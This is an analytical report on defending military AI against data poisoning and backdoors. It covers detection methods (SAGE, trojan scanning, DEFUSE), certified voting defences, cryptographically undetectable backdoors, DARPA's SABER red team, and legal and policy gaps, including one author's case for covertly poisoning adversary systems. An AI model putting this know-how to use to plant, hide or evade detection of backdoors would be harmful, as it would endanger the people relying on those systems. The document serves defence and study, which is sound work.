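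Their own method, SAGE, uses only 22 verified images, but two of these must be confirmed poisons. The other 20 are clean, two from each of ten classes. SAGE compares every remaining image with the 22, using a network trained on a separate set of photographs to place similar images close together:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}}$$

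$G$ is the verified set, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The similarity $\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$ has a maximum of 1, and $\tau$ controls how much more the closest images count. SAGE removes an image if $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5. For example, an image might have a similarity of 0.9 to one of the two verified poisons, 0.8 to the other and 0.6 to each of the 20 clean images. With $\tau=13$, close to one of the values that the team reports, its $\hat g_i$ would be about 0.76, so SAGE would remove it.

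The main tests used CIFAR-10, the set of small images also used in RAND's evasion test, with 500 of the 50,000 training images poisoned. Gradient matching, the technique behind the Witches' Brew attack, aims to make the model misclassify a single chosen image. The table gives average results over 20 trials of this technique at one attack strength.

| Defence | Poisons removed | All images removed | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
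|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE found far more of the poison than the other methods, and EPIC discarded 40 percent of the dataset to reach the same attack success rate. But removing poison can't explain all of these results. Deep k-NN left more than 460 poisons in place, yet the attack success rate fell from 95 to 10 percent. Removing 225 of 50,000 images should also lower accuracy by much less than five points. Perhaps the models with and without a defence were trained slightly differently. The counts of removed poisons are therefore better evidence for SAGE than the success rates.

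SAGE found an average of at least 480 poisoned images across all nine combinations of attack and strength on CIFAR-10. Between 35 and 51 percent of the images it removed were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images.

Backdoors were harder to remove. Han and colleagues tested four clean-label backdoors, each planted by poisoning 1 percent of the training data. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after each defence.

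| Backdoor | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% | 5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% | 7% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% | 10% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% | 7% |

FLARE, which checks all of a network's layers for abnormal activity, lowered the attacks' success rates most consistently, but the resulting models classified only 46 to 55 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 93 to 95 percent after SAGE. Activation clustering almost eliminated one backdoor and did nothing against the other three. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect can't rely on any of these methods alone.

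A developer would also have to find two confirmed poisons before using SAGE. If a share $\rho$ of the images is poisoned and an inspector recognises a share $s$ of the poisons he sees, he has to examine about

$$n=\frac{q}{\rho s}$$

images to find $q$ of them. With 1 percent poison and a perfect inspector, two poisons take about 200 images. If he recognises only 14 percent, like the annotators, he needs about 1,400. If only 0.01 percent of the images were poisoned, he would need more than 140,000. Working backwards from a known wrong output would probably be faster.

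Once the network is trained, SAGE checks 50,000 tiny images in four minutes on one graphics processor, so computing time shouldn't prevent its use on larger archives. But Han and colleagues didn't test it on satellite or radar images, which differ greatly from the photographs used to train the network. They also didn't test it against an attacker who avoids detection by making poisoned samples that differ from one another.

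### Splitting the data and voting

An attacker can design a new kind of poison that a cleaning method misses. A certified defence has a mathematical proof that it works against every kind of poison, up to a limited amount. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, is one of the simplest certified defences.

The developer splits the training data into separate parts, say 50, and trains one model on each. Each example's hash determines which part it goes into, so adding or removing one example affects only one model. All 50 models then classify each new image, and the system returns the most common answer.

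Suppose 36 models call an object a launcher, 13 call it a truck and one calls it a bus. In the worst case, one poisoned example turns a vote for "launcher" into a vote for "truck", which reduces the lead by two. The number of poisoned examples that can't change the result is therefore about half the lead:

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the top answer and the runner-up, and $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if not. The brackets mean rounding down. The lead is 23, so $r$ is 11. After 11 poisoned examples, "launcher" would still win by at least 25 votes to 24, but a twelfth could reverse the result.

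The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence and designs the poison perfectly. Altering an existing example can count as two changes, because its new hash may move it to a different part of the training data. The guarantee covers only the poison's effect on the vote. The answer may have been wrong even without the poison, and an evasion attack can still fool the models.

Accuracy falls because each model trains on a fiftieth of the data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's 50 models together classified about 70 percent of test images correctly. Han and colleagues' undefended models reached about 95 percent, though some of the gap comes from the type of network. The loss could be worse for rare objects. If the data contained 200 launchers, each model would train on about four. Running 50 models on every image also takes up to 50 times as much computing power, which few drones could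 supply.

The guarantee covers few poisoned items compared with the volume of a military feed. Even if all 50 models agreed, $r$ would be only 25, whether the archive held 50,000 images or 15 million. A ship that broadcasts its position every ten seconds adds 8,640 reports a day. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the number used to plant the gibberish backdoor in language models, a developer would need at least 500 models that all agreed, each trained on at most 0.2 percent of the text.

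A developer can put everything from one ship, camera or supplier in the same part, instead of sorting examples individually. In the launcher example, the vote would then withstand 11 hostile sources, however many examples each one sent. But an attacker who can invent ship identities could easily create more than 11. Robust averaging of updates from drones also fails once the enemy controls too many devices.

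### Scanning finished models

A customer who downloads a pretrained model usually can't inspect the data it was trained on. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme to find backdoors, or "trojans", in finished models. Work started in 2020 and expanded in 2022 to include removing them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a public leaderboard for the detectors.

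*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main ways to find a backdoor. One is weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters without giving it any input. It is fast and works best on small models, when the tester has similar models for comparison. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the parameters is too small to stand out.

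Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early version, searches for the smallest patch that makes a model assign clean images to a class $y^*$:

$$\min_{m,u}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot u),\,y^*\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask $m$ determines which pixels of image $x_i$ to replace, $u$ contains the replacement pixels, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The last term penalises large patches. The tester repeats the search for every class, so a model trained on the satellite image collection xView needs 60 searches. If most classes need a patch of about 400 pixels and "truck" needs only 20, the model probably has a backdoor that makes it label other objects as trucks.

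Trigger inversion takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. Adapting both methods from one kind of model to another, such as from images to text, took a lot of extra work.

The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that models develop without an attacker. For example, a model that has seen bombers mostly on concrete might treat a patch of concrete as a sign of a bomber. A developer who scans the model could mistake this weakness for sabotage. An enemy could still exploit it, so the developer has good reason to fix it whatever its cause.

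Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $3\times10^{23}$ possible five-token triggers. A trigger can also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, which a search for particular words would miss. A clean scan of a chatbot is therefore much weaker evidence than a clean scan of a small image classifier.

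### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Better scanners can't find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model for others can hide a backdoor from any practical test.

One backdoor construction adds a hidden signature check to a clean model. The check treats part of the input as a message and another part as its digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester could try inputs for centuries without activating the backdoor. However, someone who could read the model's code might notice the check.

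Another construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the parameters and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but tampers with the random numbers it uses. To tell the resulting model from one trained without tampering, the tester would need to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve in practice.

That stronger proof covers only some simple types of network, not the large detectors that armed forces use. It also assumes that the attacker controls the training, so it doesn't apply to someone who can only slip images into an archive. But the proof still means that no scanner can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in a model from an untrusted supplier. A customer who needs more assurance has to control the training or have someone they trust supervise it.

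### Checking inputs to a suspect model

A customer can also look for triggers while the model is running. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, do this for image encoders. An image generator redraws each picture from the encoder's features, and a separate encoder compares the original with the new version:

$$s(x)=\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(g(f(x)))\big)$$

Here $f$ is the suspect encoder, $g$ is the generator and $\phi$ is the comparison encoder. If a mark beside a launcher causes $f$ to give the launcher the features of a truck, $g$ draws a truck. The generated picture then differs in meaning from the input, so $s(x)$ is low and the program flags the input.

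DEFUSE uses public generators, encoders and images from the internet, and doesn't require the customer to have the training data or know the trigger. Chen and colleagues report that it did better than existing detectors and withstood attackers who knew how it worked. However, it has to generate a new image for every check, which would take a lot of computation for a large satellite feed. A generator trained mostly on ordinary photographs might also redraw clean satellite images badly and cause false alarms. DEFUSE only checks an image against the encoder's output for it, so a painted bomber that the encoder encodes as a bomber would pass.

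### Comparing sensors

Comparing a sensor's data with another sensor's can expose a false scene or signal that all of these methods would accept. The protection this gives depends on the rule for combining the sensors' data.

Suppose an attacker has a 30 percent chance of hiding a real launcher from a camera, the same chance of hiding it from a radar, and the same chance of fooling each sensor with a dummy. If these chances are independent, the results are as follows.

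| Rule | Real launcher stays hidden | Dummy raises an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alert if either sensor reports a launcher | 9% | 51% |
| Alert only if both do | 51% | 9% |

Each rule protects against one deception but makes the other easier. A force could use the first rule to decide where to look and the second to decide what to strike.

The chances often aren't independent, because one cause can affect both sensors. If the probability of such a cause is $k$, and each of $m$ sensors otherwise fails independently with probability $p$, the probability that all of them fail is

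$$P=k+(1-k)\,p^m$$

With $k=0.1$ and $p=0.3$, two sensors fail together about 18 percent of the time, twice as often as in the table. A third sensor lowers the figure to about 12 percent, but adding more cannot lower it below 10 percent.

Separate data sources can be wrong at the same time, often because they rely on the same satellite navigation signals. A drone sent to check a ship's broadcast position may receive the same counterfeit signal as the ship and record the false position as correct. Two companies' detectors can share a backdoor if both use the same public encoder. A dummy with metal parts and a heater can fool a camera, a radar and an infrared sensor together, though it costs more than paint. Even when the sensors detect an object, the software that interprets their readings can fail, as it did in the fatal Uber crash that RAND analysed.

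Differences in timing also leave a gap. If a radar image is ten minutes older than a ship's position report, a ship moving at 20 knots will have travelled about 6 kilometres in that time. Unless the system corrects for the ship's movement, it has to accept differences of that size, so an attacker can move a reported position by several kilometres unnoticed.

### Recovery after poisoning

Deleting poisoned data doesn't change the models already trained on it. Developers have to find those models, which is easy only if they recorded which dataset versions each model was trained on. They also have to trace indirect effects, since a detector trained on the poisoned data may have labelled images for another archive, and a smaller model may have been trained on its outputs.

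Rolling back to an earlier model is the fastest remedy. Suppose an attacker starts adding poisoned images to the training data in March, the developer releases models in February, April and July, and an analyst finds the fault in September. The February model predates the attack, but it wasn't trained on any vehicle that appeared later. If investigators can't tell when the attack began, they can't be sure that even the February model is safe.

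Retraining on cleaned data keeps the newer examples, but it takes longer, and any poison that the cleaning missed will remain. The developer must also still have the right to use the data, and a Space Force official has raised the concern that access to purchased data might end with the contract. Splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each reduces the amount of retraining. If the poison was in only three of 50 parts, the developer has to retrain only three models.

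Some methods try to repair a model without full retraining, by pruning the parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor or by fine-tuning the model on a small set of clean images. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, 2024) tested 16 such methods against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments. The methods' performance varied considerably, and most of the newer ones were not much better overall than two early ones. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that none of it remains.

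The old model's output also needs checking. The developer can run the replacement model on images stored since March and list every case where the two models' outputs differ. Analysts can then review the reports that relied on the old model's output in those cases.

### From GARD to SABER

DARPA, the research agency of the Department of Defense, launched a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2019. GARD, which has since ended, looked for defences that would work against many kinds of attack. Its teams also released public tools, including Armory, a program for testing different defences under the same conditions.

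DARPA's current programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), studies how well attacks work in the field. The programme's web page, *SABER*, says the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown" because nobody has demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings. Most demonstrations took place in laboratories where researchers controlled all the data and could see inside the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

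SABER aims to build an AI red team, a group authorised to attack a system as an enemy would. The team will combine physical objects, attacks on AI models, hacking and electronic warfare. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), lists eight places to attack. For example, an enemy could poison training data by staging a scene or gaining access to the database, corrupt the link between sensor and database, or alter the model directly.

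The test systems are a ground vehicle that drives itself over rough terrain and a drone with rotors that can continue its mission when jamming cuts off its operator. The plan gives each system a nine-month exercise with four experiments, within a 24-month programme. Bastian measures the red team's effectiveness as

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C},\qquad P=\frac{N}{B}$$

For the ground vehicle, $B$ is its average speed without an attack and $N$ is its average speed under attack. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the weights $\theta$ add to 1. The goal is for $R$ to rise 40 percent above its starting value by the last experiment.

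Suppose an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour, so that $P$ is 0.6. If $T$ and $C$ are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, $R$ is about 1.9. Halving the time and cost would raise $R$ by 45 percent, even if the vehicle went no slower. The red team could therefore reach the goal without causing any more damage, so readers of a future result would need to see all three parts of the score. (For the drone, Bastian's slides give the mission failure rate as $N$. That would lower the red team's score when it did more damage, so he presumably means the success rate under attack.)

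DARPA has awarded at least three contracts, worth about $12.6 million in total. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to SAM Daily's copy of the official notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million, according to a listing on the contract-tracking site BidPulsar, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. Both awards are dated February 1, 2026, about three months after the start date DARPA had told bidders to expect. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

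DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the programme "is not interested in defense", although the red team will share what it learns with the owners of the test systems. Some descriptions nonetheless make SABER sound like a defence project, such as the Military & Aerospace Electronics headline *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

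The same document promises tests of poisoned data pipelines but doesn't guarantee that the owners will retrain their models on the poisoned data. Without retraining, the tests will show whether the red team can get false data into a pipeline, but not how that data affects a model. SABER also excludes language models, and neither test system analyses satellite images or ship tracks.

SABER has no published results so far. Much of the work is classified Secret, and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish, so the public may never see the most useful findings.

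## Why conventional cyber doctrine fits poorly

Someone in a military organisation has to choose defences against false data, pay for them and answer for failures. US rules already assign these jobs for computer break-ins, but the rules fit less well when the data was false before it reached any computer.

Suppose a tanker's crew hides a visit to a sanctioned port by broadcasting a false position in a waiting area at sea for nine days. Antennas on shore pick up the messages, and a tracking company sells the track in good faith to hundreds of customers, including a defence agency. Five months later, a contractor uses the agency's archive to train a model that profiles each ship. The model learns that the tanker often waits there, so when the crew broadcasts the false position again, the model doesn't alert the navy using it. Nobody has broken into an account or run malicious code, and every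 file is exactly as the company sent it.

### What the rules assume

US doctrine starts from a network that somebody owns and defends. Joint Publication 3-12, the armed forces' manual on cyberspace operations, divides cyberspace into "blue" areas, which the United States and its partners protect, "red" areas, which an adversary owns or controls, and "gray" areas, which are everything else. Defensive missions deal with specific threats that have breached security measures or are about to. The tracking company's archive is gray unless the military is ordered to protect it. The track enters a blue network as an ordinary purchased file, over an approved connection.

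The rules also assume that an official can examine a system and approve it. Under the Risk Management Framework, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a senior official authorises everything inside a defined boundary to operate. Assessors would examine the navy's servers, user accounts and perhaps its model, but would have no reason to look at a tanker's transponder. If the contractor keeps retraining the model, the official may have approved the system before the tanker sailed. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners, addresses this last problem by calling for new checks each time new data enters a model.

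Access control keeps out people who lack permission. The NSA's guidance uses the US intelligence agencies' definition of data security, which is protection against unauthorised discovery, access, use, modification or destruction. The tanker's crew did nothing unauthorised on anyone's computer. International rules require the ship to broadcast, the antennas accept messages from every ship, and the agency's staff had permission to load the file.

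Intrusion detection looks for signs such as strange logins, known malicious code and unusual network traffic, and the tanker leaves none of these. The NSA's separate rule of thumb for models is that slow changes in performance more likely come from data drift, the natural change in conditions over time, while abrupt and dramatic changes more likely come from an attack. That rule would miss slow poisoning. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute about a month after the NSA guidance, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, recommended that the United States use slow poisoning itself.

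Patching works when whoever finds a flaw can send a correction to everyone affected. If a ship-tracking company finds a false track in its archive, it can delete the track, but it can't change a navy's model already trained on it and probably doesn't know the model exists.

Attribution also works differently. After an intrusion, investigators compare the attacker's code, servers and timing with those of earlier attacks. The false track includes a ship's name, which may be more than an intruder leaves behind, but the name isn't proof because someone else may have invented the track, as with the false warship tracks. Even if the crew did fake it, a policy of deterring attacks on AI would not have stopped them, because they were hiding oil and had no interest in the navy's model.

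The rules fit poorly only for data that was already false when the sensor or antenna received it. They would fit much better if an employee of the tracking company had invented the track, because the employee would have misused an account, the company's logs might show it, and investigators would have someone to question.

### Whose job it is

Several military staffs deal with part of the problem. Electronic warfare staff would take an interest in a transmitter that moved the reported positions of hundreds of ships, but not in a crew that lies about its own position, because that causes no interference. Deception specialists study how an enemy tries to mislead commanders, but may never see a training set. An intelligence analyst may know from a radar image that a tanker reporting a false position was in port, but sends that finding to the people who track sanctions. Contract staff know the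 vendor and the licence but not which models use the ship-tracking data. The contractor's developers know which models use it, but may lack the clearance to read the analyst's report.

Section 1502 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft from May 2026, shows how Congress sees the division of work. It would order a review of overlapping cyber responsibilities and put one official in charge of the security of the Department of Defense's networks. The five offices and commands it names for review, including the department's chief information officer and US Cyber Command, all deal with information technology or cyber operations. The Secretary of Defense could add others, but the draft doesn't mention the staffs responsible for electronic warfare, deception or buying commercial data, so the reorganisation could succeed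 and still leave nobody responsible for the tanker's track.

Outsourcing also divides the military that uses a system from the company that built it. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* notes that Palantir owns Maven Smart System and licenses it to the Army, and argues that such arrangements discourage the military from building the expertise to understand the system's risks. If a purchased model behaves oddly, the only people who can trace the cause may work for the company that sold it.

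The simplest remedy would be to name one official responsible for each training set. Analysts, electronic warfare staff and vendors would then know whom to tell about a false record, and that official could withdraw the data.

### Guidance on bought and scraped data

The most detailed official advice on this subject is the May 2025 guidance that the NSA wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), says only that defence companies and government bodies "are encouraged to review" it.

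The NSA recommends that buyers of third-party data check it as far as possible for malicious or inaccurate material before loading it, and digitally sign the dataset on arrival. It says they should then store the data in a signed database that records every change, and stop any training run if the database fails its certificate check. It also says they should strongly consider asking the supplier to formally certify that the data contains no known compromised material.

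The tanker's track would pass most of these checks. The signature would be valid, the database would be in order, and the tracking company could honestly sign the certificate because it didn't know the track was false. The guidance also recommends looking for statistical anomalies and checking facts against other sources. A radar image from the right day would expose the false position, but a statistical test might not, since ships often wait at sea.

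The NSA suggests relying on agreement between sources to check web pages collected automatically from across the internet. A developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. This works only if the sites are independent, and the Pravda network alone has 88. Agreement between tracking companies would not help with the tanker either, because several of them may have received the same radio messages. The NSA advises organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use such web data until better ways to establish trust exist.

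The NSA's advice to outnumber a few poisoned examples with clean data, so that the model "forgets" them, is now partly outdated. Five months after the NSA gave it, the experiments by Souly and colleagues showed that extra clean text may do little against a simple backdoor, though it still helps against errors that it directly contradicts.

Other documents set few specific duties for purchased data. The March 2025 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and separates poisoning that makes a model generally unreliable from targeted poisoning and backdoors. It provides a common vocabulary but isn't binding. The tanker's crew would not count as attackers under its scheme because they were not trying to affect a model. In September 2025, the Department of Defense announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace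 its own risk process. The new construct's five phases run from design to operations, with more automation and continuous monitoring. The published outline has no separate step for checking whether purchased training data is true.

The British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is voluntary too. It warns that developers may discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, and asks them to record where and when they obtained public data, including the addresses of scraped pages. These records would help a developer find false data later, though they would not keep it out. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for traceability in general terms.

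### What the US defence acts require

Congress has gone further than the agencies. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy bill, became law on December 18, 2025. Its cyberspace title has a separate subtitle for AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

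In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Congress gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to put a department-wide AI security policy into effect, and asked for a report on current practices by August 31, 2026. The policy must cover a list of threats, including model tampering, data leaks and supply chain attacks. The list doesn't name data poisoning, though the department could treat it as a supply chain attack.

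Congress named data poisoning, alongside counterfeit parts, as a supply chain risk in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The section requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and to make contractors follow it through procurement rules. But it sets no deadline for finishing the framework, only for a progress report, which is due within 180 days. The department must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, expects it to give vendors a market incentive to build in protection against poisoning (ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*).

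It isn't clear whether section 1513 covers the tracking company. The section covers a company if its contract with the department involves developing, deploying, storing or hosting an acquired AI system or its components, which include "data used in the development" of the system. The contractor that trained the model is clearly covered. The tracking company stores data that went into the model, but its contract may be an ordinary subscription that doesn't mention AI. If the tracking company sold the tracks to the contractor instead of the department, it has no contract with the department, and only a clause passed down by the contractor could bind it.

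The framework's starting point may also limit how much it helps with data. Section 1513 requires the department to build on NIST's security publications and on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* describes CMMC as an assessment model for contractors that handle certain regulated data. CMMC is meant to keep sensitive information from leaking. Ship tracks that anyone can buy usually aren't sensitive, and a company could fully secure them without knowing whether they were accurate.

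*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) calls for NSA guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Under Section 6602(d), the intelligence community's chief information officer must write model contract terms on rights to AI datasets, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). These terms could settle whether an agency may keep purchased data for an investigation, which matters more for recovering from poisoning than for preventing it.

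Section 1501 of the House draft for fiscal year 2027 is the provision that best fits the tanker. It would create a programme for reporting AI incidents, which would include any case where a model causes unintended harm or seriously degrades a mission, whether or not anyone broke in. The navy would have to report the missed tanker promptly, though someone would first have to notice that the model had missed it. An official could then order new tests or restrict the model's use. In the most serious cases, the department would have to confirm that the fix was in place before it continued using the system. Employees of contractors and subcontractors could report problems in good faith without retaliation.

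The House passed its version of the act by 216 to 212 in July 2026, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. On November 17, after the midterm elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain. Section 1501 comes from a subcommittee draft, so it could change or disappear even if the act passes.

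| Document | Whom it binds | Would it make anyone act on the tanker's track? |
|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance, May 2025 | Nobody | No, though the checks it recommends could expose the track |
| British code, January 2025 | Nobody | No, though its records could help trace the track |
| Section 1512, December 2025 | Department of Defense | Only if the department's policy covers false commercial data |
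| Section 1513, December 2025 | The department and, through procurement rules, its AI contractors | Possibly the contractor; the tracking company's position is unclear |
| Section 1501, House draft of May 2026 | Nobody yet | Yes, once someone noticed the model's mistake |

### What a buyer can ask of a vendor

When the agency renews its contract with the tracking company, it could ask the company to keep the original radio messages, the time each arrived, and the antenna that received it, because those details exposed the false warship tracks. It could also ask the company to mark doubtful positions instead of silently removing them, and to say which data came from outside contributors. If each record had a permanent number, the company could notify the agency when it learned that a track was false, and the agency could find its copies. The contract could also let the agency keep the data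 for investigations after the subscription ends.

An agency that buys ship-tracking data can't expect the company to guarantee that every ship reported truthfully, because the company can't know. It also can't expect the company to drop every unverified message from its main product, since civilian customers want the fullest picture of traffic. US procurement rules generally limit contracts for commercial products to clauses that a law requires or that are customary in the trade. If the agency pays $200,000 a year and its special clauses would cost the company $300,000, the company will probably refuse them. Several agencies could ask for the same terms together, or pay separately for a checked version of the tracks.

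Asking for checks can reveal military interests. If the agency asks the company to verify every tanker in one strait, the company's staff can guess where the navy is looking. Asking for checks on a random worldwide sample would reveal less, but most of the effort would go into ships the navy doesn't care about.

Tailored services can also change a company's legal position. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object loses civilian protection and becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage. In *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence*, Villanueva (2026) argues that the case for targeting a commercial satellite system is weak when it supplies an archive sold to everyone on standard terms, but much stronger when it supplies a timely product that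 helps a military track movements or choose targets. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a tracking company, whose servers may become a lawful target if a navy pays it for hourly checks on enemy supply ships.

### When false data is lawful in war

The law of armed conflict allows a good deal of deception. Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but also treats ruses as lawful. A navy at war that broadcasts false tracks for its own warships is using a ruse, and the broadcast probably remains a ruse if the enemy later trains a model on the tracks.

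A ruse becomes unlawful perfidy if it abuses the protection the law gives to certain people and objects in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy. A warship may not pose as a hospital ship to get close enough to attack. But the law of naval warfare has traditionally allowed a warship to disguise itself as a merchant ship until it opens fire.

Whether corrupting data is an "attack" matters because the strictest rules protecting civilians apply to attacks. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, and many lawyers judge a cyber operation by whether it can be expected to cause death, injury or physical damage. Under that test, the answer can depend on which kind of error the poisoned data causes. In the truck example, the program classified anything longer than 10 metres as a missile launcher. Raising that threshold to 10.5 metres would hide some launchers and endanger few civilians.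 If the poisoned data instead lowered it to 9.5 metres, the program would mistake more civilian trucks for launchers, and the military responsible could foresee that the enemy might bomb them. The enemy would still have a duty to check its targets.

Even in an operation that isn't an attack, parties to a conflict must take constant care to spare civilians. This duty is hardest to meet when the false data is public. Merchant ships use AIS to avoid each other, so a false track meant for an enemy's archive could also cause a collision. Lawyers disagree about whether data is an "object". If it isn't, altering a civilian archive without physical consequences may not break the rule against attacking civilian objects, even if it ruins the work of the journalists and insurers who use it.

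Conti argues for poisoning an adversary's military AI before a war. He proposes treating this as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. The law of armed conflict generally wouldn't apply in peacetime, but he would adopt three of its principles as policy. Planners would target only systems tied to military objectives (distinction), design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations (proportionality), and seek a concrete military advantage (necessity). He concedes that corrupted data can make misidentification more likely but not certain.

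These safeguards are more convincing for a model in a military laboratory than for public data. An attacker with access to the laboratory can choose one dataset and one trigger, but an attacker who plants false ship tracks or web pages can't control which hospitals, shipping companies or allied forces will train on them. Conti also warns that an adversary whose corrupted system killed civilians could blame the United States.

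The domestic legal basis also has a problem. US law excludes traditional military activities from its definition of covert action, and since 2018 it has counted clandestine military operations in cyberspace as such activities. The armed forces might therefore be able to poison data without the presidential finding that Conti presents as a source of accountability. He doesn't discuss ruses, which would often be the simplest justification during a war.

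Breaking into a commercial archive to alter it raises the question of whether the company is a legitimate target. Villanueva suggests looking at the company's ties to a state, what it supplies, whether it tailors the product to the conflict, whether armed forces use the product in operations, who else can get it, and what the company knows about its use. A company that sells the same tracks to insurers and navies would be a doubtful target on most of these grounds. The company may also be in a neutral country, which has its own rights. Older treaty rules on neutrality let warring states use private telegraph and telephone lines in neutral countries, but Villanueva doubts that these rules extend by analogy to companies that produce intelligence rather than just carry messages.

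### The case for ordinary cyber security

All this attention to poisoning could distract armed forces from a more common danger. An intruder who steals a password may be able to delete an alert, change a label or copy the model, and can see at once whether it worked. A poisoner has to wait months for a result he may never see. His chance of success is a product of several uncertain steps:

$$P=p_{\text{archive}}\times p_{\text{training}}\times p_{\text{effect}}\times p_{\text{occasion}}$$

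A poisoning attack succeeds only if a false record enters the archive, the developer trains on it, the model learns the intended error, and the right occasion arises while that model is in use. With invented chances of 60, 30, 40 and 50 percent for these steps, the attack succeeds 3.6 percent of the time. By comparison, if each of 20 employees has a 2 percent chance of giving away a password, an attacker has about a one in three chance of getting at least one.

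Conti, who supports poisoning, writes that a compromised engineer inside the adversary's programme would give the greatest chance of success, although recruiting one is the hardest and riskiest method. This is an insider threat, and the usual defences are background checks, access limits and logs. RAND likewise assumed in its patch study that a network intruder could do worse than alter images. The NSA says that AI data security depends on sound basic security for every dataset, so a force that neglected passwords to study backdoor triggers would be making a mistake.

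The comparison is less decisive when lying takes little effort. If thirty attempts each had a 3.6 percent chance of success and were independent, at least one would succeed about two times in three, though attempts against the same archive and developer would not be independent. More importantly, the tanker's crew lied to hide oil and never chose between poisoning and hacking. The damage to the model was a side effect that better passwords would not have prevented.

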